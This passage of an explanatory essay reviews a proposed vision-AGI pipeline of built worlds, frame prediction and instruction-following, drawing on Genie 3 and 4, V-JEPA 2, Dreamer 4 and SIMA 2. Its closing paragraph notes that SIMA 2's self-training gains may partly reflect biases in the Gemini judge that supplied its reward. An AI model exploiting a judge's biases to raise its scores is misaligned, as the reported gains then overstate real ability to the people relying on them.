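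The two goals also conflicted. As OpenAI trained its model towards the contractors' preferences, the model's scores on some public data sets fell. OpenAI countered this by mixing some of the original pre-training back in, and the contractors liked the answers about as much as before. Nobody seems to have shown that a higher ImageNet score makes a vision model worse at real tasks. Proxy tasks also remain useful as tests, and Vision Banana's developers used them to show what their general model could do.

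### Whether vision contains language

Xie and colleagues call vision a "superset" of language because people read by first recognising the characters they see. An AGI in vision would then have every ability of an AGI in language. They infer that pre-trained vision models should be orders of magnitude larger than language models.

They are right in the sense that a system that handles every possible image must also handle every text task, because any written question can be photographed. But recognising the characters is only a small part of answering the question. Someone who has never learned Chinese can copy a Chinese sentence accurately without understanding it. Blind people read Braille by touch, and nearly everyone learns to speak before they learn to read, so language does not depend on sight.

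The argument also works in reverse. A computer stores a photograph as a string of numbers, which one can print as text, so by the same reasoning language would contain vision. Both versions concern the form in which a task arrives, which does not determine what a model has to learn to solve it. The conclusion about size does not follow either. A model that does everything a language model does and more might need to be somewhat larger, but how much larger depends on how hard the additional abilities are to learn.

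The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If vision includes reading, a chat window and a program's error message are both visual environments. A vision model could read the error message, type a correction and look at the result. Vision would then already have the environment that Xie and colleagues say GPT has, and the missing environment would be a physical one.

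## The proposed pipeline: build worlds, predict frames, follow instructions

To supply the missing environment, Xie and colleagues proposed a three-stage pipeline. In Stage 0, researchers build virtual worlds. In Stage 1, an agent explores these worlds and learns to predict what it will see, which corresponds to GPT's pre-training. In Stage 2, it learns to carry out human requests, which corresponds to GPT's instruction fine-tuning. Their example is "Buy me a cup of coffee", which requires the agent to move around safely, find the coffee bar, talk to the shop assistant and pick up the cup.

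### Stage 0: building the worlds

The worlds have to be plentiful and varied, resemble the real world, and let the agent act in many ways. For the coffee task, this means cafés with different layouts, doors that open, customers who get in the way, and an assistant who answers questions.

In 2023 researchers had two ways of making such worlds. One was to scan real places and reconstruct them in 3D. Habitat, which researchers used to train agents to navigate, offered a little over 200 scanned scenes. The other was to generate scenes with a program. ProcTHOR puts 3D objects into random room layouts, so it can produce any number of rooms in which an agent can navigate, pick things up and rearrange them. But Xie and colleagues report that performance soon levels off as researchers add more of these rooms. This is probably because all the rooms follow the same rules and draw on the same stock of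 objects, so additional rooms contain little that is new.

Existing methods therefore traded quantity against realism. Any lack of realism, in behaviour as well as appearance, causes trouble once the agent leaves the simulation. For example, an agent that has only dealt with a scripted assistant may not know what to do when a real one says that the milk has run out.

Xie and colleagues suggested that neural radiance fields, networks that reconstruct a 3D scene from photographs, could help. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 instead turns a text description into a world that a person or an agent can move through. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain in *Genie 3* (2025) that the model has no explicit 3D representation of the scene. It generates 24 frames a second at 720p, each from the description, the earlier frames and the user's actions. The worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and the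 model's visual memory goes back about one minute. An agent that looked away from the counter for 30 seconds should find it unchanged, but after five minutes the counter might look different.

Agents can do little in these worlds besides move. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" command, so opening the café door and picking up the cup would use the same command. Text is often legible only if the description supplies it, so an agent can't rely on being able to read the menu.

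Genie 4, which Google announced in October 2026, adds sound and characters who can talk to the user, so the café could have an assistant who answers. A Gemini language model splits complicated events into steps and monitors the scene to keep them on track. It is unclear whether Genie 4's worlds last longer than Genie 3's. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. But Google DeepMind's own description, *Genie 4*, gives a limit of around one minute of continuous interaction, and still lists interactions between several agents as an unsolved problem.

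Google DeepMind has begun trying Genie 4 for robotics. In one demonstration, another Gemini model plans a robot's task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions. The captions describe what should happen, so the demonstration does not test whether a robot's motor commands would make it happen.

Genie eases the trade-off between quantity and realism, but it reverses the order of the plan. Xie and colleagues wanted people to build a world first and then have a model learn to predict it. Genie 3 is a frame predictor trained on real video and games, and its predictions serve as the world. The new risk is that a learned simulator, unlike a conventional one, may not apply the same rule every time two solid objects touch. It may occasionally let a hand pass through a cup, and an agent that practised there could learn the mistake.

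### Stage 1: predicting the result of an action

During pre-training, a language model learns the probability of each token given the earlier ones:

p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Xie and colleagues give no loss function for Stage 1. One reading of their description is that the agent should learn the probability of the next frame, s_{t+1}, given all the frames and actions so far:

p(s_{t+1} | s₁, a₁, …, s_t, a_t)

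The important addition is that the predictions depend on the agent's actions. If the agent pushes the café door, the next frames show it opening, and if the agent waits, they show it closed. The idea of predicting the results of actions is much older than the paper. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) cites work from 1987 that used such predictions for planning.

Xie and colleagues also write that the model should learn a "joint distribution of state and action". This requires more, because the joint probability contains two factors for every step:

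p(a_t | s₁, a₁, …, s_t) × p(s_{t+1} | s₁, a₁, …, s_t, a_t)

The second factor describes how the world responds, and the first describes how the agent chooses its actions. The paper does not explain how the agent should explore before Stage 2, when it has no tasks and so no reward to guide its choices. An agent that moved at random would spend most of its time near its starting point and would rarely see anyone buy coffee. Rewarding it for reaching frames that it predicts badly would send it to new places, but it might then stay in front of a fountain, whose drops it can never predict. It could also copy people, but that requires recordings of what people did, and the plan was meant to go beyond recorded data.

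### The size of the data

Xie and colleagues expected data compression to be central to this stage, because images contain far more redundant information than text. The difference in size is enormous. With three bytes per pixel, one minute of uncompressed colour video at Genie 3's resolution and speed takes up

1280 × 720 × 3 × 24 × 60 = 3,981,312,000 bytes,

or about 4 GB. In the same minute, a person reads about 250 words. At six characters per word, including the space, this is 1.5 kB, so the video is more than 2.6 million times as large. Most of it is repetition, since the café's walls barely change from one frame to the next. If training gives every pixel the same weight, the model learns a lot about walls and very little about whether the lid is on the cup.

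Two of the main later systems handle this differently. Dreamer 4, the agent that Hafner and colleagues trained to play Minecraft, first compresses each 640 × 360 pixel frame into 256 tokens, each a list of numbers. At 20 frames a second, that is still 307,200 tokens a minute, roughly a thousand times as many as a language model uses for the text a person reads in a minute.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts features rather than pixels. Features are numbers that another part of the network computes from the image. Their advantage is that they can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. Using features does not make the data smaller. In the robot version that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe in *V-JEPA 2*, one frame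 has 196,608 colour values, but its features consist of 360,448 numbers.

### Learning the world from recordings

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 in two steps. In the first, the network learned to predict the features of hidden parts of the picture, using more than a million hours of internet video. Xie and colleagues had considered this kind of task unsuitable without changes, because filling gaps in a recording differs from predicting what follows an action.

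Actions came in only at the second step. Assran and colleagues froze the first network and trained a smaller one, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The smaller network learned to predict the features of the next frame from the frames so far and the arm's positions and movements. This is close to the Stage 1 formula, but the model was trained on about 16,000 hours of video without actions for every hour with them, and it did no exploring itself.

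To use the model, a person gives the robot a photograph of the desired result. The system samples 800 possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and keeps those whose outcomes are closest to the photograph. It then samples new movements around these. After ten rounds, it carries out the best one, takes a new picture and starts again. Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate recorded robot movements.

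| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Each figure is an average over 20 attempts, so small differences mean little, but V-JEPA 2 is far ahead on the cup tasks. It had a lot of help compared with the coffee task, however. For picking up and placing an object, the researchers supplied two photographs of intermediate steps and one of the final result. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, so planning a full attempt of 18 movements took almost five minutes. A version of Cosmos, a video generator that predicts whole images, needed four minutes per movement and never managed to pick up an object and place it.

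Dreamer 4 comes closer to the complete pipeline. Hafner and colleagues first trained it to predict the next frames in 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft, given the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Then they trained it to predict which actions the players took and when they achieved something, such as making a tool. In the last phase, the agent practised inside its own predictions instead of the real game, which it first played in the final test. Starting from a recorded scene, it chose actions, the model generated the results, and a learned reward model scored them.

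That test was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7% of its 1,000 hour-long games and made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before the diamond, in 29%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on images and text, made the pickaxe in 11% of games by imitating the same recordings. The result supports Stage 1's idea that predicting frames is good preparation for acting, even though the frames came from recordings.

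*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field with a later passage on Dreamer 4, writes the model's prediction as p(z_t | z_{t−c}, …, z_{t−1}, a_t), where z_t is a compressed frame and c is the number of earlier frames the model uses. This is nearly the Stage 1 formula. The overview also compares the training method to that of language models.

Another experiment by Hafner and colleagues bears on whether an agent has to explore. They trained Dreamer 4 on all the video but told it the players' actions for only 100 hours. On one measure of how accurately it predicted the results of actions, it improved 85% as much as it would have with the full set of actions, and on another it improved just as much. In a further test, they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. The model still predicted the results of actions fairly well in two very different parts of the game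 that it had seen only in video without actions. By analogy, a model could learn what cafés are like from videos of strangers in them, and then need only a few hours of data from a robot to learn what the robot's movements do.

However, recordings rarely show people walking behind the counter or dropping their coffee on purpose, so a model has few examples of what happens next. Selecting clips in which the player succeeds adds to the problem. Hafner and colleagues left such clips out when they trained Dreamer 4 to predict frames, since they would have made its predictions too optimistic. An agent that explored would see its own failures.

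### Errors and cost

A model that predicts one frame at a time uses its own output as input, so a mistake can persist and lead to others. Suppose each frame has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a lasting error. A minute of video at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames, and the chance that none of them introduces one is 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 24%. Xie and colleagues do not discuss this problem.

Hafner and colleagues reduced it by adding a little noise to the earlier frames, so the model could handle small flaws in its own output. They then had a person try 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside Dreamer 4's predictions. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to add large structures that nobody had built. But Dreamer 4 uses only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects the player carries sometimes turn into something else. V-JEPA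 2 avoids much of the problem by taking a new picture after every movement. This works for short tasks, but fetching coffee requires planning well beyond the next movement, and Assran and colleagues found that predictions get worse the further ahead they go.

The paper doesn't estimate how much computing the pipeline would need either. A vision model a hundred times the size of GPT-3, as the authors expect, would have 17.5 trillion parameters. Dreamer 4 has 2 billion, yet its developers used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips to train models like it. Training the largest V-JEPA 2 network entirely on long, high-resolution clips would have taken about 60 years on a single graphics processor. Assran and colleagues cut this by a factor of about eight by using short, low-resolution clips for most of the training.

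Exploration would also require running the worlds. If the simulation ran in real time, one agent would take 114 years to gather a million hours of experience, and a thousand agents in parallel would take six weeks. Internet video is probably appealing largely because it already exists.

### Stage 2: following instructions

In the last stage, people give the agent instructions and it learns to carry them out. Xie and colleagues suggested starting with simple tasks, such as exploring and fetching, so that the agent could later break complex tasks into simple ones. They guessed that this stage would need orders of magnitude more instruction data than GPT did. The agent should develop perception as it learns the tasks. An agent that can buy coffee must be able to recognise the bar and keep track of other people, so a suitable prompt should make it report what it sees.

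SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D video games, is the closest equivalent. It sees the screen as a player does and controls the game with a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast language model that also accepts images. They trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, some made by pairs in which one person gave instructions and the other carried them out. The agent then practised in the games and earned rewards when a program confirmed it had completed a task.

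Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, despite careful prompting. SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players. This strongly supports the claim by Xie and colleagues that ordinary passive data does not produce an agent. But most of SIMA 2's game data was also recorded, so Gemini may have lacked examples of actions more than experience of its own.

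SIMA 2's skills carried over to new games to some extent. In Minecraft, which was not part of its game training, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. With help, it could also divide up complex requests, much as Xie and colleagues had suggested. Gemini Pro used a diagram of how to build a campfire to work out the steps, then passed them to SIMA 2 one by one.

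Perception, on the other hand, did not come mainly from training on tasks. When a player asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of, SIMA 2 walked up to one, read the label on the screen and answered that they were plants containing carbon. It had to act to find the answer, but its ability to read and recognise objects came largely from Gemini's earlier training on static data. It is unknown whether training on tasks also improves perception. The SIMA Team checked what Gemini had lost in coding, mathematics and science, where scores fell by between 8% and 20%, but it did not test vision. There is also reason to doubt that tasks alone would be enough to teach perception. An agent buying coffee has to avoid the other customers but does not need their exact outlines, which image generators can now paint on request without training in any environment.

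The SIMA Team also placed the agent in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, where it found its way to the places they named. This combines a generated world with an agent that follows instructions, as Xie et al. proposed, but the team gives only examples for this test and no success rate.

The last SIMA 2 experiments suggest how an agent could choose its own tasks. In ASKA, a Viking game that SIMA 2 had not trained on, one Gemini model can propose tasks that seem achievable, and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trains on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, its scores rose past 50, the threshold for success, and in some cases exceeded those of human players. However, the scores came from the same kind of Gemini judge that had supplied the training reward, so part of the gain could reflect biases in the judge's scoring. DeepSeek could avoid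 this risk by having programs check answers, but nobody has a simple program to check whether an agent has bought the right coffee.
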